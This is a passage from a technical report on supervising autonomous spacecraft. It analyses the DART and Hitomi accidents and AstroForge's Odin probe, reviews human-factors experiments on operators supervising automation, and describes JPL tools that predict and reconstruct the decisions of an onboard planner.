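The gain *K* sets how much weight the software gives the measurement. Suppose the prediction drifts by 0.6 metres each second and the software makes one correction per second. The error then settles at roughly 0.6/*K* metres, which is 6 metres for a gain of 0.1 but 600 metres for a gain of 0.001. These gains are invented, but DART's team lowered the real gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, didn't test the change properly. Investigators later showed that the original setting would have ended the cycle of restarts.

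DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres to switch on its distance measurement, but it missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. After that, its sensor gave an increasingly accurate direction to the satellite MUBLCOM but no distance, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite but misjudged how far away it was. The collision-avoidance function used the same faulty position and speed estimates as the steering, so it could not correct the mistake.

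The engineers knew of a fix for the speed error but never installed it, and their simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the software used the speed reading. Their failure analysis covered navigation components that stopped working, but not components that worked inaccurately. NASA's oversight team also missed these problems, partly because project managers had ruled that examining raw test data was out of scope.

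Nobody could intervene during the flight because DART had "no means to receive or execute uplinked commands", according to NASA. The designers considered this consistent with demonstrating autonomy. Operators saw the high fuel use when DART began its approach, up to about three hours before the impact. With a command link, they could have ordered the departure manoeuvre that DART later carried out without trouble.

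MUBLCOM survived. The impact pushed it into a higher orbit, and it went back to work after its computer restarted.

### Hitomi tried to stop a rotation that did not exist

Hitomi was a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory launched on 17 February 2016. To determine its attitude, it used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning and a star tracker to work out where it was pointing from the positions of stars. Gyroscopes have a small, steady error called a bias, so the software estimated this error with the star tracker's help and subtracted it from the gyroscope readings.

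JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the events of the morning of 26 March. Times are in Japan Standard Time, and the angles in the table are calculated from the rotation rate.

| Time | What the software calculated | What Hitomi did | What the ground could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Correct attitude | Was turning towards a new target | Uchinoura, Japan: all normal, but contact ended 9 minutes before the turn was due to finish |
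| About 04:10 | A rotation of 21.7 degrees an hour, although there was none | Used its wheels to cancel it and so began to rotate | No contact |
| About 04:14 | A star tracker reading too far off to accept | Ignored the star tracker and kept rotating | No contact |
| 05:49–06:02 | Steady on target | Had turned about 36 degrees away | Maspalomas, Spain: wrong attitude, low power, unexpected temperatures |
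| 07:31–07:44 | Steady on target | Had turned about 73 degrees away | Maspalomas: wrong attitude and temperatures |
| 09:52–10:04 | Steady on target | Had turned about 124 degrees away | Mingenew, Australia: the same signs, low power, and wheels close to their limit |
| About 10:06–10:10 | Wheels no longer able to control the attitude | Switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters, and spun up | No contact |
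| About 10:37 | Not known | Broke apart | No contact |
| 16:40 | Not known | Was already in pieces | No radio signal |

JAXA infers the events between 03:13 and 05:49 from later telemetry and simulation, because nobody could play back the data recorder. The report also gives inconsistent times for the switch to thrusters, during the Australian pass on one page and a few minutes after it in the simulation.

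The false rotation came from the bias estimate. After a turn, the software reset this estimate and let it vary widely for a short time so that observations could start sooner. The star tracker normally corrected it. This time the tracker apparently lost track of its stars just after the reset, and the estimate stayed at a high value that should have been temporary.

When the tracker recovered about four minutes later, the calculated attitude was already wrong by

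21.7 × 4/60 ≈ 1.4 degrees.

Star trackers sometimes produce stray readings, so the software rejected any reading that differed from its own calculation by more than one degree. Because the calculation was wrong, the software rejected the correct measurements, and the gap between the two widened every minute.

Hitomi also carried a Sun sensor, which could have revealed that the solar panels were turning away from the Sun. But the fault check for the Sun's direction used the attitude software's own estimate, and by that estimate the Sun was in the right place. The designers left the sensor out of this check because they did not want false alarms to interrupt the science. The sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while observations could require 30.

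The rotation, at 0.006 degrees per second, was harmless to the structure, but the wheels had to store more and more momentum. At the last pass they held 112 of the permitted 120 newton-metre-seconds. Once they reached the limit, the satellite switched to its thrusters.

The thrusters then made the rotation worse. Four weeks earlier, engineers had sent new control numbers to the satellite because it had extended a long boom and its balance had changed. The software multiplied these numbers by the torque it wanted to find how long each thruster should fire. Six of the 24 numbers had a minus sign that someone should have removed. JAXA explains the effect with a simplified case, a request for 100 units of negative torque around one axis:

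1. With the right numbers, the firing times for thrusters 1 to 4 are 0, 100, 0 and 100, so thrusters 2 and 4 fire.
2. With the wrong signs, they come out as 0, −100, 0 and −100.
3. To save fuel, the software subtracts the smallest value from all four, which gives 100, 0, 100 and 0.
4. Thrusters 1 and 3 fire instead, and that combination produces positive torque.

Each attempt to brake a positive rotation therefore sped it up. JAXA estimated from a structural analysis that the solar panels and the boom would break at rotation rates between 90 and 150 degrees per second, depending on the part and the axis.

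Preparation had failed in several ways. The contractor's operator was doing this job for the first time, with development tools that had no manual. A colleague asked another operator to run the simulator but did not make it clear that the new numbers needed checking. JAXA then ordered the upload without noticing that nobody had checked them. Rehearsals had covered the first day and normal operations, but not this change.

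There was also a separate failure of human oversight. The designers had considered an automatic alarm for when the software kept rejecting star tracker data, but decided that people on the ground could watch for this instead. The instructions to do so never properly reached the operators. From 17 March, operators used the overseas passes only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was assigned to monitor the telemetry during them. As a result, nobody saw the clear signs of trouble that the stations in Spain and Australia received three times that morning.

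### Whether better transparency would have saved them

Hitomi's telemetry showed low power in sunlight and a wrong attitude more than four hours before the thrusters fired. Those two signs would have been enough for the operators to realise that something was wrong, even without an explanation of the bias estimate. A simple alarm on the received data would have given them most of that time to respond.

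They would also have needed the right command and a station to send it from. At that stage JAXA sent commands only through Uchinoura, and the satellite did not pass over it again before breaking up. JAXA had commanded the satellite around the clock in its first days, so the overseas stations could probably have sent the command if somebody had arranged it.

If operators had ordered the thruster safe mode at 05:49, which was the obvious command, they would have activated the wrong thruster numbers themselves and could have destroyed the satellite sooner. Hitomi had another safe mode that used the wheels, and JAXA's analysis indicates that switching to it early would have reset the false estimate and avoided the thrusters. The satellite would probably have survived the morning, but the wrong thruster numbers would still have been on board.

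DART's operators knew that it was using too much fuel but could do nothing about it, so better telemetry would not have saved it. A command link might have allowed them to prevent the collision if they had recognised the fuel use as a sign of bad navigation. It probably would not have saved the mission, because DART did not have enough fuel left to complete its objectives.

Transparency before launch would have made more difference. The engineers who tested DART's GPS receiver thought its speed reading was unused, so they saw no need to correct it. The team could have caught this mistake if everyone had had access to a record of which inputs each function used.

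Both agencies recommended checks that use different data from the function they check. NASA's investigators wanted collision avoidance to have sensing fully independent of the main navigation sensors. JAXA wanted satellites to use measurements such as the Sun sensor's output and the power from the solar panels. NASA's overview does not recommend a command link for future craft, although it says nobody could act because there wasn't one.

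### What carries over to neural controllers

DART and Hitomi ran conventional software. NASA describes DART's software as mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands that could not adapt to unexpected inputs. DART therefore acted alone but had little freedom to choose its actions, so its collision supports the case for more capable software as much as the case for closer supervision.

A neural controller in Hitomi would probably have started the same rotation, because the correct response to a measured turn of 21.7 degrees an hour is to cancel it. A better controller cannot correct for a false measurement unless it also receives an independent one.

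DART's simulated receiver measured speed perfectly, and networks trained in simulation, like the one that turned InnoCube, could face a similar problem. A network trained with perfect speed readings is likely to rely on them. Engineers can reduce this risk by training with many different sensor errors, and a network trained this way might even have tolerated the error of 0.6 metres per second in DART's speed readings better than the real software did. But engineers have to think of an error before they can include it in training, and DART's team had not considered degraded sensors.

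Late changes also endangered both spacecraft. DART's engineers changed one gain and Hitomi's changed a table of 24 numbers, and neither team tested the complete system afterward. Such a test is even more important after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change thousands of weights at once and reviewers cannot inspect the change line by line.

Similar investigations would be harder if a neural network had controlled the spacecraft. NASA's board read the code and found that a restart took its speed from the GPS receiver. JAXA's investigators found the minus signs. In both cases, the correct value was then clear. A neural controller's weights contain no such obvious mistake, so engineers would have to retrain the network and test it again. Neither accident shows how often a network mishandles situations that its training did not cover.

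### Odin and the plan to fly without commands

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, sought more autonomy for its spacecraft after its experience with the deep-space probe Odin. Odin launched on 26 February 2025 to photograph an asteroid that might contain platinum. According to Snowden's *Odin't*, the company built the probe in under ten months for about 3.5 million dollars and gave it a 30 per cent chance of success.

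Much of the trouble was on the ground. The main station in Australia had technical problems during the first hours, when Odin was closest. Another station transmitted with the wrong polarisation. A dish in Kentucky lacked an amplifier, so it could not have received Odin's signal even if the probe was transmitting. *Earning the Learnings*, by AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, describes how interference from a mobile-phone tower disrupted reception at a station in India and how, during a later pass, the station's own outgoing signal overwhelmed its receiver for eight hours.

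About seven hours after launch, an amateur radio operator in Germany picked up 13 seconds of signal, the first sign that the probe was working. The company needed hours to confirm that the signal came from Odin. The data showed that the flight computer was running. The battery alone could last only about two and a half hours, so the solar panels must have supplied some power. The same amateur detected a second signal about ten hours later, but his recording was corrupted. Nobody has established what happened to the probe. Snowden's leading theory is that its solar panels did not open fully, and another is that it was tumbling.

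Odin is weaker evidence for autonomy than it first appears. If a stuck panel caused the failure, software that could diagnose and free it might have saved the probe. But onboard software could not have installed the amplifier that the ground station in Kentucky needed. Even if Odin had been healthy and needed no commands, the station could not have received its signal, and its operators would have known no more about its condition.

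AstroForge knew before launch that the transmitter amplifier on its Odin probe did not switch on by default. Its first lesson was to have future probes transmit a beacon automatically as soon as they start up. This makes a probe more transparent and requires only a fixed rule, not full autonomy.

The company's larger response is Solo, a system for running missions without instructions from the ground. It is due to fly first on DeepSpace-2 in shadow mode, where its decisions will not affect the probe. Gialich's *We Built the Spacecraft* gives the launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026. The next mission, Autonomy-1, should follow in 2027. According to the company's September 2026 announcement, quoted in Wall's *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (2026), Autonomy-1 is to complete everything after separation from its rocket "without a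 single command from the ground". Telemetry will flow only from the probe to the ground. Gialich said that month that the probe might not carry a command receiver.

Autonomy-1 could prove the same point with a working receiver that nobody used, because the transmission records would show that nobody had helped. Without a receiver, its operators could do nothing in response to even excellent telemetry, as on DART, so the mission would be transparent but they could not supervise it.

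Leaving out the receiver saves equipment and ground station time, and removes one way people can damage a spacecraft. The values that led to Hitomi's loss, for example, were sent in an ordinary, authorised command. A receiver that accepts only a few commands, such as "stop" and "enter safe mode", would remove most of that danger and still let people intervene. The Remote Agent team needed such a command when their software deadlocked.

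The balance also depends on who bears the risk. If Autonomy-1 fails far from Earth, AstroForge loses mainly its own probe. A failure in a crowded low orbit endangers other operators' property, and MUBLCOM's owner was lucky that DART's impact did little damage. The European rule that operators must be able to switch off onboard fault functions already assumes that the satellite can receive commands, and nothing in the DART accident justifies relaxing that rule for Earth satellites.

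### What two accidents cannot establish

*A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* quotes the board's chairman, Scott Croomes, as saying that there was "not one single cause". According to NASA's overview, removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the mishap. Advocates of command links, of better testing and of independent sensors can therefore all cite DART, but the accident does not show which measure would prevent the most losses on other missions.

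Hitomi's star tracker had behaved oddly 19 times before 26 March, and the satellite had survived each time. JAXA now treats those events as problems that the team should have resolved before leaving the satellite unwatched. The warnings were less clear at the time, when investigating them was one of many unfinished tasks on a new satellite and stopping for every one would have delayed the mission.

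The evidence also depends on what investigators publish. NASA withheld the full DART report in 2006, citing export controls. NASA Watch reported that a fuller version later appeared online and that NASA's press office found nothing in it that those controls covered. AstroForge wrote its own account of Odin without an outside board. The account is unusually frank about mistakes, but it also explains the company's plans for its next mission.

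The largest gap in accident investigations is that they leave out successes. The Aerospace Corporation recounts that in 2007, two years after DART, the American mission Orbital Express completed several autonomous rendezvous, some from more than 400 kilometres away. No accident board examined that mission. Smaller successes are documented even less. If a constellation's satellites enter safe mode 50 times and recover 49 times, an accident file records only the one loss.

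Two losses would be a rate of 10 per cent among 20 autonomous spacecraft but 1 per cent among 200, and neither rate means much without a comparable group of spacecraft that depended on ground control. Operators could supply some of the missing data by publishing every automatic response, along with its cause, its result and the time of the next pass over a ground station. Analysts could then count the faults that would have done lasting damage before anyone on the ground could act.

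## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Psychologists have tested how well people supervise automated systems in laboratories, cockpits and control rooms. Many of the results suggest that watching a reliable machine prepares people badly for the moment it fails. Nobody was watching when Hitomi's telemetry showed that something was wrong, and these results suggest that assigning someone to watch may not be enough. Very few participants were satellite operators, so the results do not all apply to satellites.

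### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the ones they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be rare and hard, and people no longer get the daily practice that used to prepare them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on earlier studies of industrial plants and aircraft, and many later experiments test her argument.

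Automation can sharply reduce how often operators practice handling faults. In a hypothetical case, six operators share 24 satellite faults a year, so each handles four. If onboard software then resolves 22 of them, each operator handles a fault only once every three years on average, and it is one the software could not resolve.

Without practice, manual skill fades first. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running those plants manually, which their successors would never acquire. Satellite teams may face the same problem when the people who wrote command sequences retire.

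Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the system. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks that picture and must act on very little information.

According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making people keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

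A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The supervisor can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people have to check decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if another method would work better. This favours a satellite planner with a few readable priorities over a neural scheduler that takes slightly more pictures.

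She also foresaw that automatic control could hide a fault, as the planner does with the weakening battery. She therefore wanted the automation itself to monitor for unusual trends and to make its own failures obvious.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) responds that variation in how people work is an indispensable asset, though engineers too often treat it as a liability. It argues that few of the usual remedies, such as training, procedures and automation, would work without it. The Remote Agent flight supports this view, because engineers noticed that the ion engine was still firing even though the rest of the telemetry looked healthy.

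### Losing track of what the system is doing

Researchers use the term situation awareness for noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. People can lose it even when they read every number on the display. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. According to slides by SA Technologies, the engineer Mica Endsley's company, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the aircraft correctly followed its instruction, in a mode the crew did not realise they had selected.

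In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Participants had more control in some conditions than in others. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

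Similarly, an operator can approve a planner's finished schedule without thinking about the battery, which they would have had to consider to write the command sequence themselves.

### Better routine work and worse recovery

More automation is expected to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares this trade-off to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested for the trade-off in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the computer does more of a task or takes over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

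Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a higher score, and *D* the number in which it went with a lower one. The value is +1 if the score rises with every step of automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

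| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistent an effect is, not how large. An automated system that delays recovery by one second at each step and one that delays it by an hour would both score −1 if the differences were statistically significant.

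The studies behind these averages also disagree. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scores −0.84 for both performance after failure and awareness. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a 30-person experiment, scores +0.60 for awareness and +0.80 for workload, so participants understood more with higher automation but found the work harder. In research on cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some earlier studies found a poor level of workload in drivers supervising partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

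The trade-off looked strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments included this change, and the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. However, the values for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after failure, so the result gives weak support to a design in which the satellite diagnoses a fault and the operator chooses the remedy.

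### Whether trained professionals show the same effect

Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. The scores for routine performance in those four, −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, show no pattern. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, has a score for performance after the automation failed, which is zero. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about how professionals recover from a failure.

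*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Licensed operators tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. In some runs, a valve failed to close. With more automation, crews did not handle the fault significantly worse, and they scored higher on a test of situation awareness.

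Wickens and his co-authors replied that the experiment did not test their prediction, which concerns automation that itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the experiment, the valve broke but the software that helped the crews kept working. They also objected to the awareness test, in which operators judged how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference in performance, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that higher automation left them more out of touch. Wickens and his co-authors concluded that whether their prediction holds for complex real work remains an open question.

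The dispute matters for satellites because both their equipment and their software can fail. A worn battery under a healthy planner resembles the broken valve, while a deadlocked program like Remote Agent resembles the failures in most of the laboratory experiments. The nuclear result is somewhat reassuring about worn equipment, as long as the software helps operators find the fault. A planner that works around the battery makes the fault harder to find.

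### Relying on automation too much or too little

People can rely too much on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants without a computer aid did better at monitoring than those with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report, and followed its recommendations even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

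Relying too little on automation also causes problems. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators took over manual control at night unless a manager was there. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made results worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

How much an operator should rely on an automated system depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a satellite proposes 100 manoeuvres, of which 95 are good and 5 would endanger it. One operator approves all of them. Another rejects 20, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that approving a dangerous manoeuvre does 100 units of harm and rejecting a good one does 1.

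| | Approves everything | Rejects 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous manoeuvres approved | 5 | 1 |
| Good manoeuvres rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 83 |
| Total cost | 500 | 116 |

The operator who makes fewer correct decisions does far less damage. If the satellite were choosing pictures and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, approving everything would be better. Experiments that report only how often people agreed with a system or how much they trusted it therefore cannot show whether they supervised it well.

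### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

If people lose understanding when they supervise passively, a better display might restore some of it. The US Army Research Laboratory distinguishes three levels of information that an automated system can show. The first level covers the system's goals, current state and plan. The second adds its reasons. The third, as Military Embedded Systems describes it, adds predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of those predictions.

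In the earlier example of the weakening battery, the first level would show that the planner has scheduled pictures of the volcano and the city but not the coast. The second would show the reason, which is that photographing both the coast and the volcano requires 94 watt-hours at the start of the shadow, and the planner estimates that the battery will hold 93. The third would add that this estimate has a standard deviation of, say, 2 watt-hours. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 31 per cent chance that the battery has enough energy for both pictures. An operator could then decide whether the coast is worth the risk of using some of the reserve.

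Mercado and colleagues compared displays of this kind in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant worked with all three levels of information. With more information, they performed better and trusted the agent more, but their workload and response time did not increase.

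*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, covers 17 such experiments. It finds that transparency improved situation awareness and performance overall without adding workload, although results varied with the task and the display design. The reviewers limit this conclusion to people who responded to a system's proposals or supervised it with some control, and do not extend it to people who could only monitor.

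Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of person and AI. This is a particular concern for satellites whose explanations come from a language model.

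Extra information may help people mainly when they can check it, which would reconcile these results. An operator can compare a stated energy of 93 watt-hours with the battery telemetry, but a sentence about converging railway tracks is much harder to check if the satellite has not sent the picture. None of the three works tests this explanation directly.

### Evidence from space operations

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated robotic arm in routine situations and when something went wrong. The 2014 meta-analysis, which used the results before publication, gives the experiment the most extreme scores possible, +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and awareness. The trade-off can therefore appear in a space task, but a person controlling a robotic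 arm gets feedback much faster than someone supervising a satellite through passes.

Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals from five companies for *Robot, Take the Joystick* (2024). Most worked in management or project leadership, and one had been a spacecraft operator. The interviews show what designers expect of human supervisors, but they cannot measure how well people supervise. One interviewee did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another interviewee's company let people abort an operation so that they would trust the system more, even though aborting at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous.

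One interviewee objected to the cost of hiring and training staff for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge, by contrast, argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in training. Still, all five interviewees saw value in human decisions in future missions, according to the preliminary report, *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (2024).

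Smith and colleagues also cite two 2023 experiments in which a robot deliberately used less autonomy than it could have. This improved people's situation awareness in a space setting and under long communication delays. A satellite team could try something similar by having the planner offer two schedules per satellite each week for an operator to choose between. If each choice takes ten minutes, an operator with 40 satellites would spend almost seven hours a week on it, so the method suits small fleets better.

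JPL has also tried tools with spacecraft operators, but those trials focused on predicting and reconstructing onboard decisions and did not examine how supervision skills change over months.

### Which findings apply to satellite operators

In a typical experiment, participants watch a display that updates continuously and take over within seconds or minutes. Satellite operators have to wait for the satellite to pass over a ground station. They also seldom steer anything by hand, so losing manual control skills matters little to them.

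The half-hour limit on vigilance may apply to someone who watches a stream of data from many satellites for a whole shift, but it does not apply directly to a ten-minute pass. Over months, operators can also come to expect that nothing will happen, but an afternoon-long experiment cannot measure this.

The loss of diagnostic knowledge very probably carries over to satellite operators, because it comes from lack of practice, which a delay between data and command does not restore. Operators also still have to build up a picture of the system, and short passes can lengthen the delay this causes. Suppose passes last 10 minutes and begin 95 minutes apart, and an operator needs 20 minutes to understand an unexpected schedule and prepare a command. The command has to wait for the next pass, 95 minutes after the data began to arrive. If a better display cuts the work to 5 minutes, the command can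 go out in the same pass, 90 minutes sooner. Cutting the work to 12 minutes would not get the command out any sooner, although an experiment with a continuous link would record an 8-minute improvement.

Bainbridge observed that people solve problems impressively when they are not under time pressure, and a battery that weakens over 200 days gives them plenty of time. The experiments in which people were slow to take over from automation are therefore poor evidence of how well people would handle such a fault once somebody has noticed it.

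The benefits of showing reasons apply most clearly to satellites that propose a plan and wait for approval, because Mercado's participants also chose before any plan was carried out. When a satellite acts between passes, operators see its reasons only afterwards. They might still use those reasons to find a fault in the planner, but that is a different task, and good results with proposals do not show that the same display would help with it.

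### The missing experiment

A better test would use working satellite operators and a simulated satellite with an onboard planner, with data arriving only during passes. One group would see the telemetry and the schedule, and the other would also see the planner's reasons and the uncertainty of its estimates. The planner would act before anyone could approve its decisions. Both groups would need to face several situations:

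- The battery weakens while the planner works correctly.
- The planner deadlocks but keeps sending a signal that it is healthy.
- The schedule looks strange but is nominal.
- The display gives a plausible reason that is wrong.

Experimenters would use the nominal cases to measure how often operators intervene needlessly, and the false reasons to test whether explanations make them too trusting. They would record how many faults each group found and how long the right command took to reach the satellite. They could also measure workload and whether trust matched the planner's reliability, as Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) did for people managing unmanned vehicles. To avoid a dispute like the one over the nuclear study, they should ask operators about current values, such as how full the battery is.

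The main obstacle is the number of participants. Suppose the simpler display lets operators find half the faults and the fuller one 70 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

attempts to find a fault. With one attempt per person, the experiment would need 180 operators. Thirty operators could make six attempts each, but six faults in one day would teach them to expect trouble, and the experiment would no longer test supervision of a system that rarely fails.

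Operating companies could instead add one simulated fault a month to ordinary training for half a year. With 30 people, this would yield 180 attempts and keep faults fairly rare. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so the number of attempts needed would be somewhat higher. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already collects data from its industry's training scenarios, experiments with licensed operators, and studies of novices.

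Having students do the same tasks as the operators would show how inaccurate the existing experiments' results are for professionals. Adding a group with continuous data would show whether receiving data only during passes changes the benefit of the fuller display. Detecting a change as large as the benefit itself would take about four times as many attempts, roughly 720, so several companies would probably have to pool their operators.

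## Operator trials of tools that predict and reconstruct onboard decisions

Working spacecraft operators have tried tools for supervising an onboard planner in small trials, with six and eight people. The JPL engineers who analysed how planners change operations also designed software to help with the work, in a project that JPL scheduled for the financial years 2020 to 2023. They designed it around MEXEC, an onboard planner that JPL had demonstrated on ASTERIA, a small satellite in Earth orbit, and tested it on colleagues, using the imagined tour of Neptune and Triton.

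With these tools, operators reconstruct the real flight from telemetry and compare it with flights they simulated beforehand. If any are similar, the spacecraft probably behaved as intended, even if its schedule surprised them.

### Stating goals and priorities

The work starts with a step the JPL engineers call intent capture, in which scientists and operators enter goals, such as mapping a region or watching for plumes erupting from Triton's surface. They can make one goal depend on another, for instance by asking for a second picture of a plume only if the onboard detector finds it again. They also rank the goals and choose how to measure success. If the goal is to observe ten plumes, each plume might count as 10 per cent of it.

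Teams on conventional missions rarely write down how their goals relate to each other. According to Castano and colleagues in 2022, they work this out in discussion. An onboard planner needs these relationships stated explicitly, because it may have to choose between mapping and observing a plume when it can't consult anyone on the ground. Vaquero and colleagues warn that people may be unable to state formally what they want, or may not fully understand the trade-offs. If a schedule looks odd, operators therefore also have to consider whether the planner correctly followed a ranking of goals that the team got wrong.

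The software turns the goals into a network of tasks, with each task's priority, required conditions and effect on resources such as the battery. A copy of the planner on the ground schedules these tasks for the most likely case, so a scientist soon sees whether a new observation fits. If a goal doesn't fit, the team can leave it at the bottom of the ranking, where the spacecraft will probably never reach it.

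### Predicting a range of outcomes

Operators then specify what may vary and by how much. For example, an activity may take longer or use more power than planned, the camera may reset, or a plume may have stopped erupting. For each simulation, the software samples a value for every uncertain quantity and runs the planner with a simulated spacecraft and surroundings. It groups runs with similar results into clusters and shows how often each cluster occurred. Operators inspect the clusters that come close to a limit, find the conditions that led to those results, and adjust the goals before sending them.

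*Outcome Prediction and Explainability for Mission Operations of Autonomous Spacecraft* (Candela, Vaquero and colleagues, 2023) presented this part of the work to specialists in explainable planning. By then, according to JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023), the software could also relate the measures of success to the quantities that varied. For example, an operator could see that poor map coverage usually followed a camera reset and had little to do with power. The software also learned to predict results so it could focus on the most informative simulations.

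Satellites orbiting Earth may need a new prediction every day. If a simulation runs 200 times faster than real time, as Sedaro's did, one run of a 24-hour plan takes 7.2 minutes, and 10,000 runs take 1,200 processor-hours. An operating company could rent that much computing for one satellite. For 100 satellites, it would need 5,000 processors running continuously, so it would probably have to run fewer simulations or share them among satellites in similar condition.

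### Rebuilding what the spacecraft did

MEXEC already records when each task started and ended and whether it succeeded. According to JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023), operators can therefore rebuild the executed plan after the flight without changing the flight software. They need more data to reconstruct the planner's reasoning. Castano and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the spacecraft also send compact snapshots of the planner's state. Operators can then compare the planner's predicted battery level with the actual level.

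A task can finish without achieving its goal. In a later paper also called *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024) describe a vibrating spacecraft that takes three blurred pictures. Every command finishes without an error, so the onboard software reports success, but the pictures are useless to scientists. The paper's reconstruction therefore records separately whether the task ran and whether it achieved its goal.

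To fill gaps in the telemetry, the JPL tools use a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement according to how uncertain each is. Suppose the model predicts that the battery is 62 per cent full after a set of pictures, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A sensor reads 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1. The weight given to the measurement is

*K* = 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

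and the new estimate is 62 + 0.9 × (60 − 62) = 60.2 per cent. When no measurement arrives, operators have only the prediction, and its uncertainty usually grows with every further task.

### A mapping task interrupted by a plume

One of the JPL scenarios can show how operators tell a surprising plan from a fault. All the numbers here are invented.

The spacecraft has 80 minutes to map Triton in 40 strips of two minutes each. The team has given a closer look at any plume priority over mapping. A closer look takes 12 minutes, so the spacecraft maps six fewer strips. A camera reset takes 8 minutes, so it maps four fewer. The operators run 10,000 simulations, assuming that the onboard detector will find a plume in 30 per cent of flights and that the camera will reset in 5 per cent.

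| Events in the simulation | Share of runs | Strips mapped | Battery at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plume, no reset | 66.5% | 40 | 70–74% |
| Plume, no reset | 28.5% | 34 | 62–66% |
| No plume, reset | 3.5% | 36 | 71–75% |
| Plume and reset | 1.5% | 30 | 63–67% |

The real spacecraft then maps 34 strips. An operator who expected the most likely outcome sees that six are missing and needs the rest of the telemetry to interpret the shortfall.

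| Other telemetry | Comparison with the simulations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plume detected, closer look taken, battery at 64% | Matches the runs with a plume and no reset | The plan is nominal |
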